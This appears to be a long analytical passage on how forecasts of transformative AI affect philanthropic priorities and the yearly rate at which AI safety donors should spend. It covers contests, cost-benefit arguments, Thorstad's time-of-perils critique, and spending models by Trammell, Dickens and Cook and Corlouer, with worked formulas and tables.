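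His main doubt had long been about tractability, because he expected researchers to build transformative AI with methods so different from current ones that early safety work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because his advisers showed him technical problems that seemed worth solving regardless of when AI arrived, and partly because of the forecast, since today's methods are more likely to matter if AI arrives within twenty years. His view of timing therefore raised his estimates of both importance and tractability, so the ranking depended on it more than calculating the stakes alone would suggest.

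Twenty years also suited the help he had in mind, which was supporting a new research field. New fields grow slowly, and he thought philanthropists were especially good at supporting them before they produce much. Even if the first research projects failed, the people trained on them would still be available later.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy committed mostly senior staff time to AI, because few good grants were ready to make. By October it had given about $7.5 million to the cause, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and $5.5 million of that went to a new centre led by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Karnofsky worried that he was working in an echo chamber. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than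 expected, although several prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

### From twenty years to a century

In 2021 Karnofsky made a broader argument in his blog series "The Most Important Century". By then he could draw on the reports by Cotra, Davidson, Roodman and Carlsmith. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

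Karnofsky's argument starts from how unusual the present is. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its current size, and 10⁷⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in our galaxy. Growth must therefore slow or end within a period that is short compared with our species' history. He then described a kind of AI that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Such systems could compress centuries of progress into years or decades, and they or whoever controlled them might determine how civilisation develops for a very long time. If they arrive this century, people alive now have an unusual chance to influence the outcome.

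The series relied much less on a near date than the 2016 posts did. If advanced AI arrived in 2070, this would still be the most important century, but that date would be too late to count as urgent under Karnofsky's earlier twenty-year test. The first half of the argument, that growth cannot last 8,200 years, also does little to narrow the date, because growth could easily last another 300. The case for this century in particular therefore depends on the forecasts.

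### Two contests to change a funder's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay people who could show that its beliefs about AI were wrong. It expected to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars if it got better answers. The fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could replace people in any job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, supplied its probability estimates.

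| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The thresholds show how sensitive the fund thought its grants were to timing. Persuading the fund to halve its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 would win the same prize as persuading it to roughly halve its estimate of the danger from AGI. The equal prizes make sense if a grantmaker multiplies the two estimates. Beckstead's figures imply about a 3% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2043 (0.2 × 0.15), and either change would lower it to about 1.5%.

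FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. His 20% now looks cautious, since even the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, one of the more sceptical sources, gives about the same chance of a similarly demanding kind of AGI by 2039.

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy promised a smaller contest, partly to encourage people who had already begun essays to publish them (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It asked entrants about the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Open Philanthropy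 (2023) set no thresholds and based two-thirds of an essay's score on how far it changed the judges' beliefs and the rest on how well it clarified the ideas. Six essays would share $225,000.

The contest received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for their argument from interest rates. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its training in good behaviour. Two entries won $37,500 each: David Wheaton's argument that AI is unlikely to fake good behaviour in training by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance of takeover, based on comparable past events. Another two won $25,000 each: Michael Cohen's argument that AI trained to imitate people is probably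 safe, and Alex Bates's lower estimate of risk, which took account of uncertainty in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views.

One entrant noticed that five of the six winning essays were about risk and only one was about timing. When another reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", and announced no change in grants. Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had accepted. It would have been more useful to know which grants Open Philanthropy would have cut if its probability of AGI by 2043 had fallen from, say, 30% to 10%, a change smaller than the existing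 disagreement among its judges.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

In March 2025, shorter AI timelines led 80,000 Hours, a large effective altruist organisation, to change its strategy. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity would put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well, for three reasons: AGI by 2030 had become plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier; laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place and might still be open to influence; and few people were working on the risks.

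The shorter timeline led the charity 80,000 Hours to work less on problems other than AI, but it did not change the order of the charity's list, which AI had topped since 2016. 80,000 Hours stopped most new research into careers in other causes and set a higher standard for other jobs on its job board, but kept its old articles available and went ahead with a general career guide. Writing a new article on another subject takes time away from writing about AI, whereas adding a job listing takes little work.

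This is a sensible response to a deadline if the charity's staff are right about it. But 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, which by the usual framework makes each extra hour spent on them more valuable. A reader writing as untanglerfish suggested that the charity commit to returning to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or AI failed a chosen test by 2030. The charity had said only that it would work out which signs should make it reconsider. A public commitment would have been better, because staff hired for their knowledge of AI will find it hard to decide later that the charity should do something else.

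### If the median is 2060

Most of longtermists' reason to prevent extinction applies whether it would come in 2031 or 2060, because the 29 years between those dates are about 0.003% of a future that could last a million years. But a later date weakens the case for spending now, because donors in the 2040s would know much more about the AI systems they were trying to make safe.

Other people reach a similar priority without counting future generations. The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some American government agencies will spend about $4 million to save one life. At that price, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth around $1,300 trillion. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering that risk by a hundredth of its size is worth about $2.2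 trillion to Americans alone. Shulman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more on such risks than governments do.

His case depends more on the date, because people alive now have fewer years to lose as time passes. In a rough model, the remaining lifetimes of the world's 8 billion people are spread evenly between zero and 90 years, for an average of 45, and $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves a child who will live another 60 years. Spending $1 billion on nets then adds 12 million years of life. The last column shows how much $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction to do as much good for people alive today.

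| Year of extinction | Years lost by the average person alive in 2026 | Fall in the probability of extinction needed to match malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 40 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2040 | 32 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 2060 | 17 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 2100 | 1.4 | 1 in 950 |

Moving the date of advanced AI from 2031 to 2060 makes the test a little more than twice as hard to pass. Nobody knows within a factor of two, or probably ten, how much risk $1 billion removes, so this change matters less than it seems. A median of 2060 also leaves a fair chance of much earlier dates, when people alive today have more to lose. Shulman's case therefore still holds with a 2060 median, though it is somewhat less than half as strong, but little of it remains by 2100.

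The two cases can also support different projects. If safe AI would cure the diseases of old age, delaying it by ten years would mean that many people alive today die of those diseases. A longtermist might accept those deaths for a small reduction in risk, while a donor who cares only about people alive now might not.

### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the longtermist case while accepting its ethical view that future people count as much as present people. He also assumes, as many longtermists do, that the risk of extinction this century is high, at about 20%. He then asks what follows if the risk stays at 20% in every later century.

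Count each century that humanity survives as one unit of value. With a constant risk r per century, the expected number of centuries still to come is (1 − r) ÷ r, which is 4 when r is 20%. Surviving this century is then worth 5 units, one for the century itself and four for those expected after it. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so the gain is

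0.10 × 5 = 0.5

or half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, survival is worth 50 units, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, and the gain is again half a century. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent and the future shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century.

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, halving a 20% risk this century is worth two and a half centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth a little over half a century. The gain becomes vast only if the risk soon falls and stays low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the results of his formula for halving a 20% risk this century.

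| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 centuries gained | 8 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 410 | 15 |

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he replies that the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for protecting the world. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century,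 and a hostile AI or an engineered disease might follow the settlers.

Thorstad mentions AI as a possible cause of lasting safety only in a footnote. Nick Bostrom has suggested that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If AI does end the danger, its arrival date determines how long the danger lasts. With a later risk of 0.1%, ending the danger after one century rather than five raises the gain from 41 centuries to 100. The level of later risk matters more, because if AI reduces the risk only to 1%, the gain is ten centuries even when the danger ends within one. A short timeline also does not strengthen the longtermist case if AI produces new weapons as quickly as new defences. And a single entity in charge of everything could itself be a permanent catastrophe.

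A longtermist can reply that she doesn't need to be sure the risk will fall. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI lowers the risk to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Halving this century's risk would then gain 100 centuries in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for an expected gain of about 10 centuries, twenty times Thorstad's figure. This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as settled. But nearly all of the gain comes from the 10% chance, and it is hard to see what evidence we could have now about whether civilisation will be safe for a thousand centuries. By the standard Karnofsky used in 2016, that 10% is much closer to Pascal's mugging than his own estimate was.

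Thorstad's objection does less to weaken the comparison with other causes. If $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 27,000, and 8 billion people live in each future century, it is still worth about 150 million years of life under the constant-risk model, twelve times what the malaria nets achieve. A donor who accepts all of Thorstad's claims about later centuries could still put AI first if $1 billion can lower the risk by that much.

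## How fast should a donor spend if AI may arrive soon?

A donor who prioritizes AI safety still has to decide how much to give this year. AGI might make money worthless, because people are either dead or so rich that grants no longer matter. If so, she wastes whatever she hasn't spent when it arrives. For a donor who expects AGI in seven or eight years, published models that assume money becomes worthless give spending rates of about 20% to 35% a year. One model in which money keeps its value after AGI gives 5% a year, even when the median forecast for AGI is ten years away.

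### Giving now or later

The question of how fast to give arises even without AI, and people tend to answer it inconsistently. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill points out that nobody objects when an 18-year-old who wants to do good spends four years at university first, or when a rich university spends only about 5% of its endowment a year. Yet many people find it strange for a donor to invest her money and give it later. He suspects they accept whatever is customary.

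The obvious reason to wait is that investments grow. At 7% a year after inflation, which MacAskill considers optimistic, money multiplies about 7.5 times in thirty years. He still thinks growth may be the least important consideration, because charities differ far more than that in cost-effectiveness. By the figures he uses, malaria nets save a life for about $3,500, while the American government spends about $7 million to save one, two thousand times as much. A donor who found such a difference while waiting would gain far more from learning than from investing.

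Good giving opportunities also appear and disappear. Eradicating smallpox cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, and nobody can fund it again. MacAskill guesses that a richer world uses up its best opportunities faster than new technology creates others. Even so, waiting can sometimes do more good. He imagines a donor whose best option does 1 unit of good and gets 20% worse each year, with a 10% chance each year that an option worth 2 units appears. The chance that it appears within seven years is 52%, so a donor who waits can expect to do at least 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 units of good, slightly more than the 1 unit from giving immediately.

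A donor's values may change while she waits to give. MacAskill thinks she should trust her later self if careful reflection changed her values, but not if she has merely grown richer and more attached to her comforts. A donor-advised fund stops her from spending the money on herself, but she could still choose worse charities. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), Dickens put the yearly chance that a long-lived institution abandons its purpose or loses its money at around 0.5%, and the yearly chance that an individual effective altruist drifts away at something like 10%.

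Some people argue that giving now earns a better return than the stock market because poor families who receive cash earn 30% to 39% a year on what they invest. MacAskill replies that the donor can't direct those gains to whatever does the most good next. The gains spread through the economy until they grow only as fast as the world economy does, so they amount to a fixed bonus that a later gift would also bring. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* compares waiting with giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it themselves and, at 7% a year, would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. This is a fair challenge to a donor who wants to hold money on behalf of the poor, but the beneficiaries of safety research can't invest the grant that pays for it.

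For an AI safety donor, spending that brings in like-minded donors or researchers is a form of investment, because their later work serves the same goal. It often has a higher return than shares. MacAskill lists such spending among the most important considerations in deciding when to give.

The best-known argument for waiting comes from the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he studied two funders of the same cause who care about the future to different degrees. The patient funder does best to give nothing at first, because the impatient one is already spending faster than the patient one would like. Suppose they have equal funds, returns to spending are logarithmic, and the impatient funder discounts the future by 5% a year and the patient one by 1%. By Trammell's formula, the patient funder starts giving only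 after the impatient one has spent everything, which takes about 24 years.

That result may not carry over to AI safety, where the best grants could disappear while a funder waits. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a more recent defence of the idea, concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### How the chance of AGI changes the spending rate

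MacAskill counted the risk that a catastrophe makes money worthless as only a mild reason to give sooner. One of his examples was the Stern Review on climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. A donor who expects a 50% chance of AGI within seven years is assuming a yearly chance of almost 10%, which is almost 100 times as high. If AGI would make her money worthless, that risk becomes one of the largest considerations in deciding how soon to give.

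In his 2020 essay, Dickens added to the discount rate only the chance that AGI would lead to an outcome extreme enough to make money useless. Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was then 2043, so he put AI's contribution at 3% a year at most. Metaculus's July 2026 forecast of October 2032 for general AI would raise that maximum to about 11%.

A short derivation shows what this does to the spending rate. The numbers that follow are a worked illustration, not a published recommendation. Suppose a donor starts with a fund B, earns a return r, and gives away a constant share s of what remains each year. Her yearly giving is then sB at first and grows at the rate r − s. Suppose also that the good she does each year is the logarithm of what she gives, so that going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. She gives less weight to later years for two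 reasons: a discount rate δ, which covers value drift and other disasters, and the hazard rate h, because a grant counts only if she makes it before AGI. Adding up all future years gives

total good = (ln s + ln B) ÷ (δ + h) + (r − s) ÷ (δ + h)²

Giving a slightly larger share does more good each year but leaves a smaller fund for every later year. The two effects balance when

s = δ + h

With logarithmic returns to spending, the best spending rate does not depend on the investment return r. A higher r makes waiting more profitable, but it also makes the donor richer later, when an extra dollar does less good, and these two effects cancel exactly.

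The hazard rate is about 0.69 divided by the median wait. A δ of 1% is reasonable for an institution, since Dickens's estimates of drift, expropriation and extinction from other causes add up to slightly less than that. The spending rate is then about 3% a year for a median of 30 years, 11% for 7 years, and 24% for 3 years. An individual with a 10% yearly chance of drifting away should spend 12% a year even with a 30-year median, which is faster than the institution would spend with a 7-year median.

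Logarithmic returns are only one possibility. Trammell gives the general formula, which with the hazard rate added becomes

s = (δ + h − (1 − η)r) ÷ η

Here η measures how quickly returns diminish. When a donor doubles a year's spending, the value of an extra dollar is divided by 2 to the power η. If η is 1, that value halves, and the formula reduces to δ + h. If η is 0.5, the value falls by 29%, and if η is 2, it falls by three-quarters.

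| Diminishing returns (η) | Investment return | 30-year median | 7-year median | 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2% | 17% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 30% | Keep waiting | Keep waiting | 18% |
| 1 | Any | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% | 20% | 27% |

When returns diminish slowly and investments grow by 30% a year, a donor with a seven-year median always does better by giving a little later. No spending rate is therefore best, even though never giving is the worst choice. This holds as long as δ + h is below (1 − η)r, which is 15% here, so it fails with a three-year median. The 30% return matters because some donors expect AI shares to earn that much. But the formula assumes they earn it forever, and $1 million growing at 30% a year would become $36 billion after forty years. The result is better read as a reason for such a donor to wait while the high return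 lasts.

The best spending rate also depends on the shape of the timeline. If returns are logarithmic and we ignore δ, the rate is 1 divided by the *average* wait for AGI, not the median. A donor certain that AGI will arrive in seven years should give a seventh of her fund each year, or 14%. With a constant hazard and the same median, the average wait is ten years and the rate is 10%. If she instead spreads half the probability evenly over the next seven years and the other half evenly over the 93 years after that, her median is still seven years, but the average wait is 28.5 years and the rate is only 3.5%. Someone with a broad timeline like Ord's should therefore spend more slowly than his median suggests, at least until the distribution narrows.

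A high yearly chance of AGI also weakens the arguments for patience. In MacAskill's example, an option twice as good as giving now has a 10% chance of turning up each year. If AGI also has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the two are equally likely to come first, so waiting as long as it takes for the better option is worth 2 × ½ = 1 unit, the same as giving now. Waiting is worth about 0.6 units if the median time to AGI is 3 years, and about 1.6 if it is 30. In the example with two funders, a 10% yearly chance of AGI shortens the patient funder's wait from 24 years to about five.

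Trammell's result is still useful to a donor who disagrees with the rest of her field about timelines. Suppose her median timeline is 30 years, the other donors' median is 7 years, and each side has half the money. She would think the others are spending too fast, and by the same formula, her best response is to wait about nine years while they spend.

### Keeping money for the world after AGI

Dickens built a model in 2021 to check the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending. In the model, all AI safety donors act as one, and once a decade they decide how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The time until AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain and follow log-normal distributions, so either can be many times its median. If AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research, everyone dies; otherwise, humanity survives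 and the donors spend what is left on whatever good opportunities exist then.

In this model, leftover money has logarithmic value, which keeps the spending rate low. With a median AGI arrival date around 2050, in line with surveys of AI researchers at the time, the best rate peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a century away, the best rate is zero for fifty years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI has not arrived.

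An earlier draft gave the leftover money no value and aimed only to minimise the chance of extinction. The best spending rates were much higher, and in some cases the donors spent everything at a certain point. Dickens dropped that version because it made the answer trivial, since a donor who can spend money only on AI safety will obviously spend a lot on it. His objection is reasonable for a donor who also cares about poverty or animals and expects those causes to need money after AGI, but it is less persuasive for a fund that exists only to support AI safety.

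### Money, research and influence

The most detailed model of the problem is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it between research, meaning knowledge and people that help make AGI safe, and influence over the companies and governments that decide how to build it. With the central values that Cook chose, the stocks change each year roughly as follows:

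- change in money = investment growth − spending on research − spending on influence
- change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
- change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition − 25% of existing influence

The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the year's research spending produces only 23% more new research, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more new influence. Research goes out of date slowly, while half of any influence disappears in about three years. The competition factor makes influence more expensive as other groups try to sway the same companies. Cook set this factor at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and let it fall to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times what it did in 2015.

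The model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness, and each can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so a small increase in preparedness helps most when the chance of success is 50% and barely helps when success is very unlikely or nearly certain. The same increase adds about six and a half times as much at 50% as at 4%. The model weights the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and finds the spending schedule that maximizes the total.

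Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three AGI timelines and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030 and the gain over spending a constant 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence.

| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | Spend 25%, gain 37.6% | Spend 18%, gain 18.4% | Spend 15%, gain 11.8% |
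| 10% (medium) | Spend 30%, gain 39.3% | Spend 12%, gain 14.9% | Spend 10%, gain 12.0% |
| 4% (hard) | Spend 35%, gain 12.3% | Spend 8%, gain 5.9% | Spend 5–6.5%, gain 1.6% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 14.9% would raise a 30% chance of success to about 34.5%. That is an enormous benefit if the alternative is human extinction, but it comes from tripling the spending rate for years. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best schedule is barely better than spending at a constant rate.

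They estimated that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% a year. Open Philanthropy had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of about $17.8 billion. They assumed Open Philanthropy intended at least a sixth of its money for AI, which gives a rate of just under 3%. If it intended less, the true rate was higher.

How much money a funder has matters because the curve is S-shaped. In the model, halving a funder's money reduces its success to about 69% of the original level, while multiplying the money by ten raises success to a little over twice that level and leads the funder to spend at a much higher rate. A funder with little money saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

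These results were soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, and $17 billion of the $32 billion they attributed to effective altruists belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the co-founder of FTX. That money disappeared when FTX failed the next month. They had also assumed that effective altruists' money was growing by 20% a year, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune it grew by about 6% a year from 2015 to 2022. Their main conclusion still holds, because they had tested 5% growth and found that the best spending rate was still above the actual one. But the risk that the fund itself collapses is another reason for a donor to discount the future.

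### How much weight can the model bear?

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". A month after publication he added a simulation that drew almost all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and used it to look for simple spending rules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best rule with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary.

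The simulation is a better guide than the table for a donor who is unsure of the inputs. It supports spending somewhat faster than the community did in 2022, but not ten times faster. A rough check also supports a lower rate than the table's 12% a year. The simple formula in the previous part gives about 5% with Cook's 2% discount rate, 8.5% long-run growth rate, diminishing returns and a median of 2040. The difference must come from features the formula leaves out, such as the rising price of influence.

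Trammell reviewed the model and thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but he found mistakes he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned spending after a warning that AGI is close. Cook expected research money to do less then, so he used an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. For $500 million, the lower exponent reduces the result from 6.5 to 1.4 if money is counted in millions, but raises it from 0.81 to 0.97 if money is counted in billions. The choice of unit should not determine whether the result rises or falls. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, so this mistake does not affect the table, though it does affect the results about warnings.

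Trammell's other objection applies to any donor who controls only part of the budget, because she has to consider how other donors will respond to her spending, as in his example of the two funders. Cook thought that AI safety funders had similar enough goals to be treated as one funder. That assumption was reasonable in 2022, when most of the money came from two sources, but it will be less reasonable if many of Anthropic's staff become donors with their own views.

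### Spreading donations over an unknown number of years

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens asked the question again in 2026 for his own donor-advised fund. This time he assumed that money is worthless after AGI and ignored investment returns. He reasoned that early grants can have compounding effects, while later ones benefit from better information. Since he didn't know which mattered more, he would give the same amount every year if he knew when AGI would arrive.

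He splits the fund according to the probabilities because the date is uncertain. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, he spends half the fund at 20% a year over five years and the other half at 10% a year over ten. He therefore gives 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. Using a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, he would give around 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and smaller amounts later. He tried a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which puts more probability on very late dates, and got similar results. He recommends repeating the calculation each year, since another year without AGI changes the probabilities.

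This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it favours early spending. Money in the five-year plan runs out after five years, even though an early grant is just as useful if AGI comes later. With logarithmic returns, the best plan in the same example is to spend 13.3% a year for five years and then 6.7% a year. The difference grows when AGI might come almost immediately. With a constant 10% chance each year, a donor following Dickens's rule gives away 26% in the first year, compared with 10% under the simple formula.

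| Model | Median wait | Spending rate at first | Money after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula (η = 1, δ = 1%) | 7 years | 11% | Worthless |
| Dickens's 2021 model | 10 years | 5% | Useful |
| Cook and Corlouer | 8 years | 25–35% | Worthless |
| *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* | 7 years | 20% | Worthless |

### Why the models disagree

Dickens's two answers differ by a factor of four, and the shorter median explains little of the difference. In the simple formula, moving from a ten-year to a seven-year median raises the rate only from 8% to 11%. The bigger change is that in his 2021 model, money left over after AGI still had value. A donor who is unsure whether it will can discount for only part of the hazard. If there is an even chance that money stays just as useful after AGI as before, a seven-year median gives a rate of 6% a year instead of 11%. If money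 will be more useful during the intelligence explosion than it is now, as MacAskill has recently argued, the best rate could be lower still.

Limits on hiring also affect how fast donors should spend. Dickens's 2021 model lets donors turn any amount of money into research at once. Cook and Corlouer allow for steeply diminishing returns but keep them the same every year. Yet they thought that grantmakers in 2022 had too few people to vet proposals and too few good projects that could grow. If grantmakers can fix these shortages by funding new groups, large sums will do more good in a few years than they would now. That is a reason to delay some direct spending, but to fund immediately the people and organisations that will make the later spending possible.

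A reader of the 2021 model suggested that researchers were scarcer than money, and asked how to divide them between doing research and recruiting others. Dickens modelled this for a field with 1% of the people it needed, a 20% yearly return on recruiting and a median forecast of 2050 for advanced AI. The best plan was to only build the field until 2050, though he wasn't sure he had modelled the problem correctly. Cook and Corlouer have a second model of this kind, in which a field can use up its people, skills and trust in short bursts of direct work. The field should use up no more than about 3% a year if the median is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030. These low rates don't mean that donors should save their money, because building a field costs money too.

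Another reader of Cook and Corlouer's work suspected that the high spending rates were wrong, because lowering the standard for grants that far would do harm and give effective altruists a reputation for waste. The model leaves out such harm and assumes that every extra dollar does at least a little good, so it probably overstates the best spending rate for a field with few strong proposals.

All these models leave out work that other people fund. Cook and Corlouer thought this was their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If companies, universities and governments will do a great deal of safety research anyway, one funder's schedule hardly matters. If others will do or fund more of it each year, donors have a reason to give sooner. Dickens writes that this expectation strongly affects his own donations. But outside research might raise preparedness to the steep part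 of the S-shaped curve, where later grants would do more good than early ones.

A donor might also get a warning before AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer considered a case in which funders learn that AGI is six months away and manage to spend a tenth of their money in that time. Their chance of success was 36% higher than without a warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money spent, it was 56% higher. In their model, a warning also raised the best spending rate beforehand, probably because they assume that earlier research and influence make last-minute spending more effective. Trammell's objection about units affects these results most, so their direction is more believable than their size. A warning also may not be clear enough to act on, since forecasters who watched METR's measurements rise for years still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

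### What is a better timeline worth?

If the spending rate depends so much on timelines, research that improves timeline forecasts might be valuable. Cook extended the model to measure that value. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039, and asked what a funder certain of one would gain by learning that the other was right and changing its spending to match.

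In Cook's worked example, a funder who wrongly believed in the medium timeline has a 17.8% chance of success, and correcting the mistake raises it to 21.3%, a gain of 20%. A funder who wrongly believed in the short timeline goes from 12.7% to 17.2%, a gain of 35%. Cook's summary gives the gains as 40% and 20% but assigns the larger one to the funder who wrongly believed in the medium timeline. In his analysis, however, he found that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which matches the example. That also makes more sense, because a funder who has spent too fast can't get the money back, while one who has spent too slowly still has it.

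The gain was close to zero when the funder's confidence in the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, and it was very small even when confidence moved from 40% to 60%.

The simple formula shows why. Trammell also worked out what it costs to spend at the wrong rate. With logarithmic returns, if x is the actual rate divided by the best one, the mistake is as bad as losing this share of the fund:

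1 − x × e^(1 − x)

At x = 1.2, the loss is under 2%. The table applies the formula, again with δ at 1%, to donors who hold the wrong median and never correct it.

| Median she believes | Median she should believe | Rate she chooses | Best rate | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 8 years | 11% | 10% | 1% |
| 7 years | 10 years | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 7 years | 3 years | 11% | 24% | 22% |
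| 3 years | 7 years | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| 30 years | 7 years | 3% | 11% | 39% |
| 7 years | 30 years | 11% | 3% | 67% |

A donor therefore gains little from debating whether the median is seven years or eight, but a great deal from avoiding a fourfold error. Dickens suggested in 2020 that improving estimates of the discount rate could be one of effective altruism's top priorities. That is plausible for very patient funds, whose estimates of the long-run rate can differ tenfold, but much less plausible for a donor choosing between two similar forecasts.

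The loss estimates also apply only to a donor who never corrects her mistake. A donor who starts at 3% and learns after two years that the median is much nearer still has about 94% of her original fund, before investment returns, to spend on the right schedule, while one who starts at 24% has about 62%. This is a reason to lean towards the slower rate when two timelines seem equally likely, provided the donor will speed up when the evidence changes.

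Cook noted that in 2022 the community was spending more slowly than it should have even if his medium timeline was right. By his numbers, funders could decide to spend faster without first settling which timeline was right.

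## What have the large funders done as timelines shortened?

Cook and Corlouer estimate that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year in 2022, less than the model's optimal rate under any of its main timelines. Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about six times its 2024 figure. Anthropic's shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation may eventually add tens of billions of dollars a year to charitable giving of all kinds, but they have not yet given most of that money.

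### Coefficient Giving's budgets

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will expand research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

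Commitments often cover several years. The $68 million for Epoch AI is spread over three years and the $70 million for Redwood Research over two, so the two grants add $138 million to the commitments but pay out only about $58 million a year. If many other grants work this way, yearly payments have grown more slowly than the commitments in the table.

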